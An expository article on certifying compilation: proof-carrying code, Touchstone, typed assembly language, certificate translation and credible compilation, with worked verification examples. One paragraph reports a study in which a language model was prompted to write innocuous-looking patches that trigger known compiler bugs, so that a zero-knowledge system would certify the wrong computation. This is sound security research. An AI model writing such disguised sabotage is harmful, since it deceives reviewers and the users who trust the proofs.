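# Certifying compilation: compilers that prove each translation correct, and the same idea in machine learning

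## What a certificate is and what checking one establishes

A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code. A certifying compiler also produces a certificate for each program it compiles. The certificate is data that a small independent program, the checker, can use to confirm a stated property of that one output. The property may be that the machine code never accesses memory outside its own area or, more broadly, that it does only what the source code allows. The person who runs the checker does not need to trust the compiler. The idea took shape in the 1990s with proof-carrying code, and researchers now apply it to compilers for neural networks and to programs that language models write.

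Compilers are hard to trust because they rewrite a program as they translate it. A modern compiler takes the program through several intermediate representations, the forms between source language and machine code, and rewrites it along the way to make it run faster. Each rewrite is correct only under certain conditions, and a compiler that gets a condition wrong changes what the program computes. Some compiler bugs cause a crash, which the user notices at once, but a miscompilation produces wrong machine code without warning. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) notes that a miscompilation can go unnoticed until the application fails in production.

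*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a compiler bug in a short function. The function sets a signed variable x to 1 and an unsigned variable y to 255, then returns the result of x > y. It should return 0, for false, but the version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled it to return 1 at every optimization level. To find such bugs, Yang and colleagues built a generator of random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently miscompiled some valid program.

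Compilers still have such bugs. LLVM is the software that optimizes Rust programs and generates their machine code. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) counts at least 124 miscompilations that LLVM's developers fixed between July 2024 and September 2026 and that could plausibly affect Rust. Some bugs go unnoticed for years. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) reports a GCC miscompilation that goes back to a code change from 2006 or earlier. Such bugs survive because ordinary programs seldom trigger them. Tan and colleagues built 13 existing programs with buggy and repaired versions of the compiler. In 447 of 552 comparisons, the two versions produced byte-identical binaries, and in the rest, no input they ran gave different results. This is reassuring for most users, but anyone who does hit such a bug may struggle to find the cause,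 because programmers look first in the source code, which contains no mistake.

### A certificate for a single answer

Certificates are much older than compilers. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that produces, with each output, an easily checked proof that this particular output is correct. It traces the practice back to a partial check for multiplication in al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. One of its examples, the greatest common divisor, is small enough to work through by hand.

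Suppose a program receives the numbers 212 and 60 and returns 4 as their greatest common divisor. Along with the answer it returns two more numbers, 2 and -7. These are the certificate. The checker first divides 212 and 60 by 4 and finds no remainder (212 = 53·4 and 60 = 15·4), so 4 is a common divisor. It then computes

2·212 - 7·60 = 424 - 420 = 4.

This equation rules out a larger common divisor. Any number that divides both 212 and 60 also divides 2·212 and 7·60, and therefore their difference, which is 4. No number above 4 divides 4, so 4 is the greatest common divisor.

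The argument does not depend on how the program found the two numbers. The usual method, the extended Euclidean algorithm, finds them by repeated division: 212 = 3·60 + 32, then 60 = 32 + 28, then 32 = 28 + 4, and 4 divides 28. Working backwards, 4 = 32 - 28 = 2·32 - 60 = 2·212 - 7·60. But a program that guessed 2 and -7 at random would have produced an equally good certificate. The user also doesn't need to know the theorem that such a pair always exists. The theorem matters to the programmer, because without it the program might have nothing to return.

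A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. The gcd checker would reject 8 because it fails the division test. It would also reject 2, which passes that test but has no valid certificate, because 212x + 60y is a multiple of 4 for all whole numbers x and y. A checker is complete if it never rejects a true claim that comes with a correct certificate. The gcd checker is also complete. It accepts 17 and -60 as well as 2 and -7, since 17·212 - 60·60 is also 4. It rejects the pair 2 and -6, even though the answer 4 is right. A rejection is therefore less informative than an acceptance, because it shows only that the answer or the certificate is wrong.

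Soundness rests on two facts, which Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues prove separately in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013). The first is the mathematical fact that the answer is correct if the certificate passes the prescribed test. The second is that the checker's code halts and accepts exactly when the test succeeds. The second can fail even for a short checker. The algorithm library LEDA contains a program that finds a maximum matching in a graph, which is the largest possible set of edges of which no two share an endpoint. The description of the algorithm and its implementation takes up 15 pages, while the checker fits on one. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to verify the checker, they found that it never tested whether the edges of the proposed matching belonged to the graph.

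Even so, a page is easier to get right than fifteen, and a proof that an algorithm is correct does not rule out bugs in its implementation. In 1993, a researcher sent LEDA's developers a graph that their program had declared impossible to draw without crossing edges, along with a drawing that had none. The algorithm was correct, but their implementation had a bug. Go's standard library, which uses a version of the extended Euclidean algorithm to generate RSA keys, recently had a similar problem. Comments in the code justified it by citing a machine-checked proof for another library, BoringSSL. Arquint (2026), in *GCD*, found that the Go code departed from the proved algorithm in two ways. Each violated the proof's invariants, the statements that must hold every time execution reaches a given point, and neither the code's author nor three reviewers had noticed.

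Arquint later proved, by a different argument, that the existing code does return correct results. Before that, Arquint and one of the library's maintainers had established that the worst outcome was a failure to generate a key, because defensive checks in the key generation code would catch a wrong result and return an error. Checking each output protected users while nobody had a valid proof of the algorithm as written.

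### What must still be right

Someone who accepts the answer 4 because it passed the check still relies on the checker's code, the compiler that translated the checker, and the processor that did the multiplication. These are part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold and that nothing else checks. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, traces the concept to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. For verified software, it lists as components of this base formal models of system parts (such as a mathematical description of a processor, which may be inaccurate), parts that have no formal model (such as the linker or the operating system), and the tools that check the proofs.

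Proof assistants and SMT solvers do most of that checking. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, lets a person state a theorem in a formal language and build a proof of it, partly with automatic procedures. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the theorem only if every step of the proof obeys the rules of the logic. An SMT solver, such as Z3, takes a logical formula about numbers, arrays and the like and tries to decide, without human guidance, whether any assignment of values makes it true. To prove that a claim always holds, a verification tool gives the solver the claim's negation. If no assignment satisfies the negation, the claim has no counterexample. The two kinds of tool complement each other. For example, Arquint used a verifier that sends its proof obligations to Z3, and used Lean to prove key lemmas on non-linear arithmetic that the verifier could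 not prove.

The kernel of a proof assistant is a certificate checker. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that automatic procedures in Rocq (formerly Coq) construct an explicit proof object, which the kernel then checks. A procedure can therefore call any outside program, however unreliable, without enlarging the trusted computing base. A user who accepts an SMT solver's verdict without a certificate to check must trust the whole solver. Monniaux and Boulmé cite a count of about one critical bug a year in Rocq's kernel, but they think it highly unlikely that compiler developers would prove something false by accidentally triggering one.

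### What it means to preserve a program

The claim to check is obvious for a greatest common divisor, but for a compiler somebody has to define it. The usual requirement is refinement, which means that every behaviour of the output program is one that the source program allows. Requiring source and output to behave identically would be too strict, because languages such as C leave some choices open. For example, C does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so one source program may have several permitted behaviours, of which the compiler picks one.

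Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, adds a proviso. Suppose the source divides by zero and never uses the result. A good compiler deletes the useless division, and the output then runs smoothly where the source would have gone wrong, a behaviour the source never had. To permit such optimizations Leroy demands refinement only for safe source programs, those that cannot execute an undefined operation. If S is the source program and C the compiled one, the condition reads:

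if S is safe, then for every behaviour B: if C can exhibit B, S can exhibit B.

A weaker alternative is to require only that C meets a given specification whenever S does. Suppose the specification is "print a prime number", S prints 7 and C prints 11. C meets the weaker requirement but does not refine S. Refinement does imply the weaker requirement for any specification that excludes undefined operations. If S meets such a specification, S is safe, so refinement guarantees that every behaviour of C is a behaviour of S and therefore meets the specification too. A single proof of refinement thus covers all such specifications.

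### Three guarantees, and how to get from one to another

With "C preserves S" standing for whichever of these relations one has chosen, Leroy distinguishes three ways to obtain a guarantee. A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof about the compiler itself:

for all S and C: if Comp(S) = C, then C preserves S.

A verified validator is a separate program that compares source and output after the fact. The proof concerns the validator, and the compiler can be anything:

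for all S and C: if Validate(S, C) accepts, then C preserves S.

This is the definition of soundness, applied to translations. Completeness is out of reach in general, because no program can decide for every S and C whether one preserves the other. A sound validator has to reject whatever it cannot establish, and will turn away some correct translations. (It can still be complete for one particular kind of optimization.)

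A certifying compiler returns a proof along with the code:

CComp(S) = (C, p), where p is a proof that C meets a specification.

The specification need not mention S. In proof-carrying code, it was typically a fixed safety property. The recipient runs a checker on C and p, and only that checker needs to be verified to guarantee the specified property as strongly as a proof about the compiler would.

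These forms are closer than they look. Take an ordinary compiler Comp, which nobody has proved correct, and a verified validator, and wrap the one in the other:

```
Comp'(S):
    run Comp(S)
    if the result is an error, return the error
    if the result is C and Validate(S, C) accepts, return C
    otherwise return an error
```

Comp' is a verified compiler. Suppose Comp'(S) = C. The wrapper returns C only if Validate(S, C) accepts, so by the validator's theorem C preserves S, as the definition of a verified compiler requires. The proof assumes nothing about Comp, so it holds even if Comp has bugs. A certificate checker can replace the validator, provided the certificate proves that C preserves S.

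However, Comp' may refuse to compile a program that Comp would have translated correctly. For an optimization whose input and output are in the same language, the wrapper can instead return S unchanged when validation fails, so the user loses only some speed. A compiler can also combine passes that are proved correct directly with passes that are checked by a validator. If C preserves an intermediate program and that program preserves S, then C preserves S, so a chain of verified passes is itself verified.

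The reverse construction starts from a verified compiler and produces certificates. It needs a proof assistant like Rocq, in which a proof is an object that one can compute with: a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Let P be the proof of the compiler's correctness theorem, in the form

for all S and C: if Comp(S) = C and S meets the specification, then C meets the specification.

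The new compiler CComp takes S together with a proof q that S meets the specification. It runs Comp to obtain C, then applies P to S, C, q and the fact that Comp(S) = C. This yields a proof p that C meets the specification, and CComp returns C and p. The proof assistant's own checker verifies p. Leroy offers this as a theoretical possibility. The certificate would be huge because it contains the proof that the compiler is correct for every source program, although it might be possible to specialize it to S.

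### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers one output. The numbers 2 and -7 do not certify the greatest common divisor of 213 and 60, and a certificate for today's build does not guarantee that the compiler will produce acceptable code tomorrow, after a programmer has changed a line. Alkassar and colleagues say explicitly that, under their method, the program that computes the answers may be faulty and sometimes return nothing the checker can accept. A verified compiler does not guarantee that it will produce code either. By Leroy's definition, a compiler that reports an error for every source program is verified, though useless, and he leaves it to testing to show whether a compiler handles the programs people care about.

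The other gap is between the property a checker confirms and the property the user needs. It is harder to notice because every check succeeds, and someone must still decide whether the two properties match. Yang and colleagues make this point about verified compilers, which depend on formal descriptions of the source and target languages that are long and easy to get wrong. Tan and colleagues show how the problem can arise in zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a short cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, so that others can accept the result without repeating the computation. The proof refers to the compiled binary, so if the compiler has mistranslated the source, the system produces a valid proof of a different computation from the one the developer wrote.

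Tan and colleagues asked a language model to exploit this gap in 20 projects by writing patches that look like routine improvements and leave the source code's behaviour unchanged. In 11 of the projects, it found a patch that triggered a known compiler bug, at a median cost of about $40 per project. Most of these patches only made the program fail on a valid input. One exception was a patch to a photo editor's darkening adjustment. At one setting, -128, the compiled program returned the original pixels, which the proof system would have certified as the darkened image. A reviewer could have proved this patch correct at the source level. Tan and colleagues advise such projects to count the compiler as part of their trusted computing base and track its known bugs.

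## Touchstone and proof-carrying code

An operating-system kernel can read and write all of a computer's memory, so untrusted code running inside it can do a great deal of damage. Running such code there is sometimes still worthwhile, as with a packet filter, a short routine an application supplies to pick out the network packets it needs. The kernel runs the filter on every packet that arrives, because handing each one to a separate program first would be slow. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) looked for a way to run such a filter inside the kernel at full speed without trusting whoever wrote it.

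The existing methods all had drawbacks. The BSD Packet Filter (BPF) interpreted filters written in a small special-purpose language and checked their memory accesses as they ran. Software fault isolation inserted similar checks into the machine code. SPIN, an experimental operating system, accepted extensions written in a safe part of the language Modula-3, but its users had to trust the Modula-3 compiler. A kernel could also require a digital signature, but a signature shows where code came from, not whether it is safe, and even trusted people make mistakes, as Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code*.

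### Code that arrives with a proof

In proof-carrying code, the kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies code must also supply a formal proof that the code obeys it. The policy for packet filters let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. A filter also had to leave certain registers alone and, to guarantee that it stopped, branch only forwards. A precondition listed what the filter could assume when it started, for example that register r1 held the packet's address and that the packet was at least 64 bytes long.

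The policy also includes a verification-condition generator. It reads machine code and computes a verification condition, a logical formula whose truth implies that the code is safe. The supplier runs the generator, proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code. The kernel runs the generator again on the code it receives and checks that the attached proof proves the resulting formula. If someone has altered the code on the way, the formula will usually be different and the proof will fail the check. If the proof still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy and is safe to run. Code that passes needs no further checks while it runs.

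Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in optimized assembly language for the DEC Alpha, a fast processor of the time. Checking each proof took at most a few milliseconds:

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
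| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Once loaded, the filters ran about ten times as fast as their BPF equivalents and about 25% faster than versions with software fault isolation. The other methods took less time to start up, so the proof-carrying filters saved time overall only after processing enough packets. For the TCP filter, this took 1,200 packets against BPF, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against software fault isolation. The university network on which Necula and Lee recorded their test traffic carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took only about half a minute to arrive.

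Producing the proofs was harder than checking them. The theorem prover, which Necula and Lee call a toy, needed 5 to 10 seconds for a filter, and at first a programmer sometimes had to give it facts about arithmetic. The filters had no loops. A program with a loop needs an invariant at the start of the loop, because a proof cannot follow each repetition separately. Necula and Lee also certified a checksum routine with a loop, which ran twice as fast as the kernel's own C version, but they had to write its invariant by hand. They considered the need for invariants the main obstacle to automatic proofs.

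### How Touchstone produces the proofs

A compiler can supply much of what these proofs need, because it has to work out the types of variables and the conditions for each optimization anyway. *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes Touchstone, a compiler that uses this information. Touchstone translates a type-safe subset of C into Alpha assembly language. The subset leaves out casts, pointer arithmetic and explicit freeing of memory, which can make C programs unsafe. Every array carries its length, and the language requires a check that each index lies within the array. These bounds checks slow a program down, so Touchstone removes those it can prove redundant.

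The compiler emits a type specification for each function and an invariant for each loop, along with the assembly code. The type specification is a precondition on the arguments and a postcondition on the result. The invariant gives the types of the registers in use at the start of the loop, plus any facts needed to justify removing a bounds check. The verification-condition generator then goes through each function once and produces its condition. A theorem prover searches for a proof of the condition and writes it out, and a proof checker confirms that every step is valid and that the proof establishes this condition. The checker works in LF, a small typed language in which a formula is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so checking a proof amounts to type-checking an expression.

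Users need to trust only the condition generator, the proof checker and the logical rules they apply. If the compiler emits unsafe code or a false invariant, the condition has no valid proof. If the prover makes a mistake, the checker rejects its proof. A weak prover could still fail on safe code, but Necula and Lee argue that this should seldom happen, because the compiler removes a bounds check only after a simple procedure of its own has shown that the check always succeeds. The prover must then prove the same arithmetic facts, so it only needs to be as good at arithmetic as the compiler.

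### An array sum, step by step

Necula and Lee illustrate the process with a function that adds up an array of integers:

```
int main(int a[]) {
  int i, s = 0;
  for (i = 0; i < length(a); i++) {
    s += a[i];
  }
  return s;
}
```

The compiler passes the array in two registers, with its address in a0 and its length in a1. It keeps i in t0 and s in v0, which also returns the result. Written as assignments, the assembly code is:

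```
      v0 := 0                 s = 0
      t0 := 0                 i = 0
L1:   INVARIANT v0 : int and t0 >= 0
                (the loop changes t0, t1, v0)
      t1 := t0 - a1           i - length(a)
      if t1 >= 0 go to L2     leave the loop
      t1 := a0 + 4*t0         address of a[i]
      t0 := t0 + 1            i++
      t1 := memory[t1]        read a[i]
      v0 := t1 + v0           s += a[i]
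      go to L1
L2:   return
```

The type specification has the precondition a0 : array(int, a1) and a1 >= 1, which means that a0 points to a non-empty array of a1 integers. The postcondition is v0 : int. The compiler removed the bounds check before the read of a[i] because i starts at 0 and only increases, and the loop ends when i reaches the length. The invariant includes the lower bound on i as t0 >= 0.

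The condition generator works through the code with symbols in place of numbers. It assumes the precondition and reaches L1 with v0 and t0 both equal to 0, so the invariant must hold for those values. It then considers an arbitrary pass through the loop. For this it gives t0, t1 and v0 new, unknown values, about which it assumes only the invariant. At the branch it follows both paths. If t0 - a1 >= 0, the function returns, and the postcondition must hold. Otherwise, the code reads from address a0 + 4*t0, since each integer takes up four bytes, and the generator adds the condition saferd(a0 + 4*t0), which means that this address is safe to read. When it comes back to L1, the invariant must hold for the new values. The complete condition is:

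```
for all a0, a1, rm:
  if a0 : array(int, a1) and a1 >= 1, then
    0 : int and 0 >= 0, and
    for all t0, t1, v0:
      if v0 : int and t0 >= 0, then
        (if t0 - a1 >= 0, then v0 : int) and
        (if t0 - a1 < 0, then
            saferd(a0 + 4*t0) and
            t0 + 1 >= 0 and
            v0 + sel(rm, a0 + 4*t0) : int)
```

Here rm stands for the contents of memory, and sel(rm, x) for the value stored at address x. To prove the memory read safe, the prover uses a rule about arrays:

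if e : array(T, n), 0 ≤ i and i < n, then saferd(e + 4·i).

If a0 stands for e, a1 for n and t0 for i, the precondition gives the first premise, the invariant gives 0 ≤ t0, and the branch gives t0 - a1 < 0, so t0 < a1. The read is therefore safe. A companion rule shows that the value read is an integer, and the rest is simple arithmetic.

Without t0 >= 0 in the invariant, the proof would fail, because nothing would rule out t0 = -3, which would cause a read 12 bytes before the start of the array. The proof would also fail if the compiler had mistakenly produced a loop that exits only when t1 > 0. The last pass would then have t0 = a1, so the premise t0 < a1 would be false and the read would be just past the end of the array.

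### What certification cost and what it caught

Necula and Lee tested Touchstone on eight C programs, including image filters, quicksort and a decompression routine from gzip. On average, its code ran about 10% faster than gcc's and about 12% slower than that of cc, DEC's own compiler, both with all optimizations on. The C compilers had an advantage because they inserted no bounds checks. Touchstone removed every check in six of the programs. In three of these, the programmers had to add a one-line precondition requiring, for instance, that an index passed to a function lie within the array. The compiler then checks the precondition wherever the program calls that function. In the other two programs, the indices depended on the contents of other data structures, so Touchstone had to keep some checks.

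The proofs were on average 2.5 times as large as the machine code, and the invariants and type specifications added about 30% of its size. Compilation took 72% of the total time, proving 22%, and condition generation and proof checking about 3% each. The recipient needs only the last two steps, so it had little work to do. Without the certifier, Touchstone was 20% slower than gcc and 72% slower than cc, which Necula and Lee attributed to its being an early prototype.

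The certifier also helped find bugs in the compiler. An ordinary test reveals a miscompilation only if the compiled program goes wrong on the chosen input, whereas the certifier examines every path through the code. Necula and Lee say that it caught many errors early and that they found only one it missed. They credit it with cutting the compiler's development to three person-months. However, they do not count or describe the bugs it caught, and it may have missed more than one, since they could learn of a missed bug only by finding it some other way.

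Two years later, *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (Colby, Lee and Necula, 2000) extended the approach to a widely used language. It described a compiler that took Java bytecode, the intermediate form in which developers distribute Java programs, and produced Intel x86 machine code with a proof that the code obeyed Java's typing rules. A Java system normally verifies the bytecode and then relies on an interpreter or compiler to run it correctly. With this compiler, the recipient checked the machine code, so a compiler bug could not cause the recipient to run unsafe code.

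The Java compiler handled objects, exceptions and floating-point numbers, but not yet threads or loading new classes while a program runs. Its proofs were only 10–40% of the size of the code, and Colby and colleagues expected a new format to reduce this to 5–10%. The comparison with Touchstone's ratio of 2.5 is not quite fair, because the Java compiler did not yet remove array-bounds checks, and code that still checks each index leaves less to prove.

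### Safe code that computes the wrong result

If a bug made Touchstone emit t0 := t0 + 2 in the array sum instead of t0 := t0 + 1, the compiled function would skip every second element and return 7 instead of 10 for an array containing 2, 3 and 5. In the verification condition, only t0 + 1 >= 0 would change, to t0 + 2 >= 0, which is just as easy to prove. Every read would still lie within the array and the result would still be an integer, so the certifier would accept the code. It would also accept a function that always returned 0. The GCC bug described earlier, in which x > y gave 1 instead of 0, would pass the same kind of check because both results are integers.

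This limit is reasonable for a kernel that runs an untrusted filter. A filter that selects the wrong packets inconveniences the application that supplied it but doesn't endanger anyone else. Someone who compiles their own program, however, mainly wants it to compute the right result. Necula and Lee left out full equivalence between source and output to keep the checking simple.

Necula and Lee did find a way to catch some of these errors during development. In the array sum, t1 holds first a difference, then an address and then an array element. If the compiler used three registers instead, the verification condition would stay the same apart from the names of variables. The same is true when the compiler reorders independent instructions. They could test these two kinds of transformation by comparing the conditions before and after. A pass that turned t0 + 1 into t0 + 2 would fail this comparison,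 although its output would pass the safety check. They suspected that the comparison could be used as a general test of correctness for such passes, but they had not proved it. Other optimizations can legitimately change the condition.

### Types instead of proofs, and fewer parts to trust

Typed assembly language replaces the logical proof with types. Perconti explains in lecture notes that every value in ordinary assembly language is a pattern of bits, and any operation can apply to it. Typed assembly language distinguishes integers, pointers to data and the addresses of code, and allows each only its proper operations. The certificate consists of type annotations, and the checker is a type-checker. *From System F to Typed Assembly Language*, by Morrisett, Walker and colleagues, shows how a compiler can produce such code from System F, a small theoretical language. Each step of their compiler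 translates the types along with the program, whereas a conventional compiler discards the types early. *TALx86*, by Morrisett, Crary and colleagues, applies the idea to a large part of the instruction set of Intel's 32-bit processors.

A compiler that already tracks types can produce these annotations without a theorem prover. But types are less flexible than logical formulas. Necula and Lee observed in 1998 that the typed assembly language of the time could not establish memory safety once a compiler had removed bounds checks, as Touchstone does in the array sum.

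Both approaches still depend on much unchecked software. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, notes that a user of typed assembly language must trust the typing rules, the type-checker and the assembler that produces the machine code. In proof-carrying code, the largest trusted part is the condition generator, which was 23,000 lines of C in the Java system. If it has a bug, the supplier may prove the wrong formula, and the recipient will accept the proof. The rules about types, such as the array rule above, must also be correct. Researchers had proved such rules by hand, often for simplified versions of the systems they built.

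Appel's alternative removes the condition generator and leaves very little to take on trust. He describes the processor directly in higher-order logic, a logic strong enough to express most of modern mathematics. A machine state consists of the registers r and the memory m, and each instruction is a relation between the state before it and the state after it. For example, an instruction that loads register i from the address r(j) + c leads from (r, m) to (r', m') if

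r'(i) = m(r(j) + c), the address r(j) + c is readable, and nothing else changes.

The requirement that the address be readable comes from the safety policy. A real processor would carry out the load anyway, but in the logical description a forbidden load leads to no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. Necula and Lee had used a similar model in 1996 to justify their condition generator, but their proof was for human readers. In foundational proof-carrying code, the recipient's checker examines the justification as part of the proof. For instance, the supplier can no longer assume the array rule, but must define arrays in terms of memory and prove the rule from that definition.

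The recipient then trusts the proof checker, the description of the processor and the safety policy. Appel's description of much of the Sparc processor's instruction set took about 1,600 lines of logic. The policy treats any instruction missing from the description as illegal, which may be inconvenient but is never unsafe. But the proofs became much harder to construct. By 2001 Appel and his colleagues had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs and were still working out how to handle data that a program can modify after creating it.

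Foundational proof-carrying code makes the guarantee of safety more trustworthy but doesn't extend it beyond safety. Appel expects "type-safe bugs" to remain, which can make a program behave incorrectly but not insecurely.

### Carrying a proof of correctness through the compiler

To rule out the faulty array sum, the certificate has to show that the function returns the sum of the elements. A compiler cannot usually prove such a property by itself, but a programmer can, with the help of a proof assistant. Programmers normally do this for the source code, while the recipient runs the compiled code and may never see the source. Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues (2006), in *Certificate Translation for Optimizing Compilers*, proposed that the compiler translate the proof along with the program. A certificate translator must satisfy the following condition:

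if c certifies that program p meets specification φ, then the translation of c certifies that the compiled p meets the translation of φ.

For a compiler that does not optimize, this is fairly easy, because the verification conditions of source and output are almost the same. An optimization can invalidate the old proof even when it is correct. Barthe and colleagues show this with a small program in which b, c and n are constants:

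```
i := 0
x := b + i
repeat
    i := c + i
    y := x * i
until i = n
return y
```

The specification requires the result to be at least b*n. The programmer's proof uses the invariant that y = x*i, x >= b and i >= 0 at the end of each pass. When the loop ends, i equals n, so y = x*n, which is at least b*n.

Now the compiler determines that i is 0 when the program computes x, so x always equals b. It replaces the second line with x := b and the multiplication with y := b*i. The program still returns the same result, but the proof no longer works. Showing that y = x*i holds after the next pass now requires proving that b*(c + i) = x*(c + i). This proof needs the fact that x = b, which exists only in the compiler's analysis, while the invariant implies only that x is at least b.

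The solution is to add x = b to the invariant and have the analysis produce its own certificate that this equation always holds at that point. The translator combines this certificate with the programmer's proof. The recipient does not need to trust the analysis or the translator, because an error in either would only leave the compiled program without a valid certificate.

Some optimizations delete a variable that still appears in the proof. Barthe and colleagues keep it there as a "ghost" variable, which has no effect when the program runs. In their early experiments, the certificates stayed the same size when the compiler deleted unused variables, and grew in proportion to code size for constant propagation, the optimization in the example. These results came from a prototype for a small intermediate language, and Barthe and colleagues left C and Java for later.

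They also considered the construction Leroy describes, in which a verified compiler's correctness proof becomes part of every certificate. They objected that such certificates would be large and that the recipient would need the source code. Their work was partly motivated by mobile phone software, where the recipient has only the compiled program.

Certificate translation would stop the faulty array sum if a programmer had specified that the function returns the sum and had proved this for the source. Most programs have no such specification or proof. For these, a certificate can instead relate the compiler's output directly to the source, as credible compilation does, so that the source program serves as the specification.

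## Credible compilation, with certificates that the output matches the source

When the source program is the specification, a certificate has to relate two programs instead of describing one. In *Credible Compilation*, Rinard (1999) proposed a compiler that certifies each optimization with a proof that the transformed program correctly implements the original. A checker examines both programs and the proof. If the proof is invalid, the compiler can discard the transformed program and keep the original.

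Marinov's thesis (2000), titled *Credible Compilation* like Rinard's report, describes a bug in Sun's C compiler that a proof of safety would miss. The test program had a loop that ran i from 0 to 9 and each time added i to the variable that a pointer p pointed to. To save time, the compiler copied that variable into a temporary one before the loop, did the additions there and wrote the total back at the end. This fails when p points to i, as it did in the test. i ended up as 15 without optimization and 45 with it. The optimized program is wrong but type-safe, like the faulty array sum.

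A proof that a compiled program correctly implements its source often establishes safety too. For example, if the source language is type-safe, the compiled program is also type-safe. Rinard still saw a separate use for proof-carrying code, because it can establish properties that the source language cannot express, such as that a program never executes a sequence of instructions that may damage the hardware.

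### Two proofs for each optimization

To optimize a program, a compiler usually analyses it to find out whether a change is legal, then makes the change. Rinard's certificates contain a proof for each stage. For the analysis, the compiler supplies invariants of the original program, such as "c is always 3 here", and proves them with rules that go back to Floyd's work on program proofs. For the change, it supplies a simulation relation, which maps points and values in one program to points and values in the other, and proves that each step of one program has matching steps in the other. The second proof can use the invariants.

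The compiler must preserve only what an outside observer can see, such as the final values of global variables, and may change local variables freely. The exact requirement changed over time. In 1999, Rinard required every execution of the original that reaches the end to have a counterpart in the transformed program with the same final values. He noted that if the original never terminates, any program meets this requirement, and his remedy was to require the same in the other direction as well. *Credible Compilation with Pointers*, by Rinard and Marinov, instead required every finished execution of the transformed program to have a counterpart in the original. Marinov's thesis added that the transformed program may run forever only if the original may do so on the same input. With this addition, the requirement is refinement in the sense used earlier.

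Marinov also changed the checker. Rinard's proofs were long because they referred to individual program statements. Marinov borrowed the verification-condition generator from proof-carrying code and added a second one that executes both programs symbolically. This made the proofs much smaller, but users had to trust a larger checker.

### A certificate for constant propagation

In Marinov's main example, the compiler replaces a variable in a loop with its constant value. The two programs below omit a procedure call and a global variable that he includes. A prime marks the lines and variables of the transformed program.

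```
     original                  transformed
1:   i := 0               1':  i' := 0
2:   c := 3               2':  c' := 3
3:   i := i + c           3':  i' := i' + 3
4:   if i < 24 go to 3    4':  if i' < 24 go to 3'
5:   return i             5':  return i'
```

The certificate has three parts: invariants of a single program, relational invariants that connect the two programs, and a list of matched transitions. Axon, a compiler with certificates written by a coding agent, uses the same three parts, as *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) explains. Each invariant must hold just before the program executes the line in question:

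```
line    invariant of the original    relational invariant
1       none                         none
2       none                         i' = i
3       c = 3                        i' = i
4       c = 3                        i' = i
5       none                         i' = i

transition in the transformed program    match in the original
1' to 2'                                 1 to 2
2' to 3'                                 2 to 3
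3' to 4'                                 3 to 4
4' to 3'                                 4 to 3
4' to 5'                                 4 to 5
```

The checker starts with the invariants of the original program. For each transition from one line to the next, it gives i and c unknown values, a and k. It assumes the invariant at the first of the two lines, executes that line symbolically and tests whether the invariant at the next line holds.

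| Transition | Assumed | Values afterwards | To prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | nothing | i = 0, c = k | nothing |
| 2 to 3 | nothing | i = a, c = 3 | 3 = 3 |
| 3 to 4 | k = 3 | i = a + k, c = k | k = 3 |
| 4 to 3 | k = 3 and a < 24 | i = a, c = k | k = 3 |
| 4 to 5 | k = 3 and a ≥ 24 | i = a, c = k | nothing |

All five tests succeed. The proof is an induction on the number of steps, so it is not circular to assume c = 3 at line 3 and use that to prove c = 3 at line 3 again. Execution first reaches line 3 from line 2, where the proof assumes nothing about c. Every later arrival comes from line 4, and the tests show that c is still 3 if it was 3 the time before.

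The checker then executes both programs together. It gives i' the unknown value b and tests the relational invariants in the same way:

| Transition | Assumed | Values afterwards | To prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1' to 2' | nothing | i' = 0, i = 0 | 0 = 0 |
| 2' to 3' | b = a | i' = b, i = a | b = a |
| 3' to 4' | b = a and k = 3 | i' = b + 3, i = a + k | b + 3 = a + k |
| 4' to 3' | b = a and b < 24 | i' = b, i = a | a < 24 and b = a |
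| 4' to 5' | b = a and b ≥ 24 | i' = b, i = a | a ≥ 24 and b = a |

Only the third test depends on the optimization. It uses the fact that k = 3, which the first set of tests has established. At the branch, the checker must consider both ways the transformed program can go, because the guarantee covers all its executions. For each of these, the original needs only one matching path. The certificate specifies that path, and the checker requires a proof that the original takes it, which is why the last column includes the conditions a < 24 and a ≥ 24. At line 5, i' = i means that both programs return the same number, 24. An endless run of the transformed program would also match an endless run of the original, since every transition has a match.

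A single transition can match several transitions in the other program. For example, nothing reads c' any more, so a later optimization can delete line 2', and the program then goes straight from the first line to the third. In the certificate for that deletion, this transition matches two transitions of the program before the deletion.

Now suppose the branch at line 4 goes to a new line 6 instead of line 3. Line 6 sets c to 5 and then goes back to line 3. In the original, i takes the values 3, 8, 13, 18, 23 and 28, so the program returns 28. If the compiler doesn't account for the new assignment and still replaces i + c with i + 3, the transformed program returns 24.

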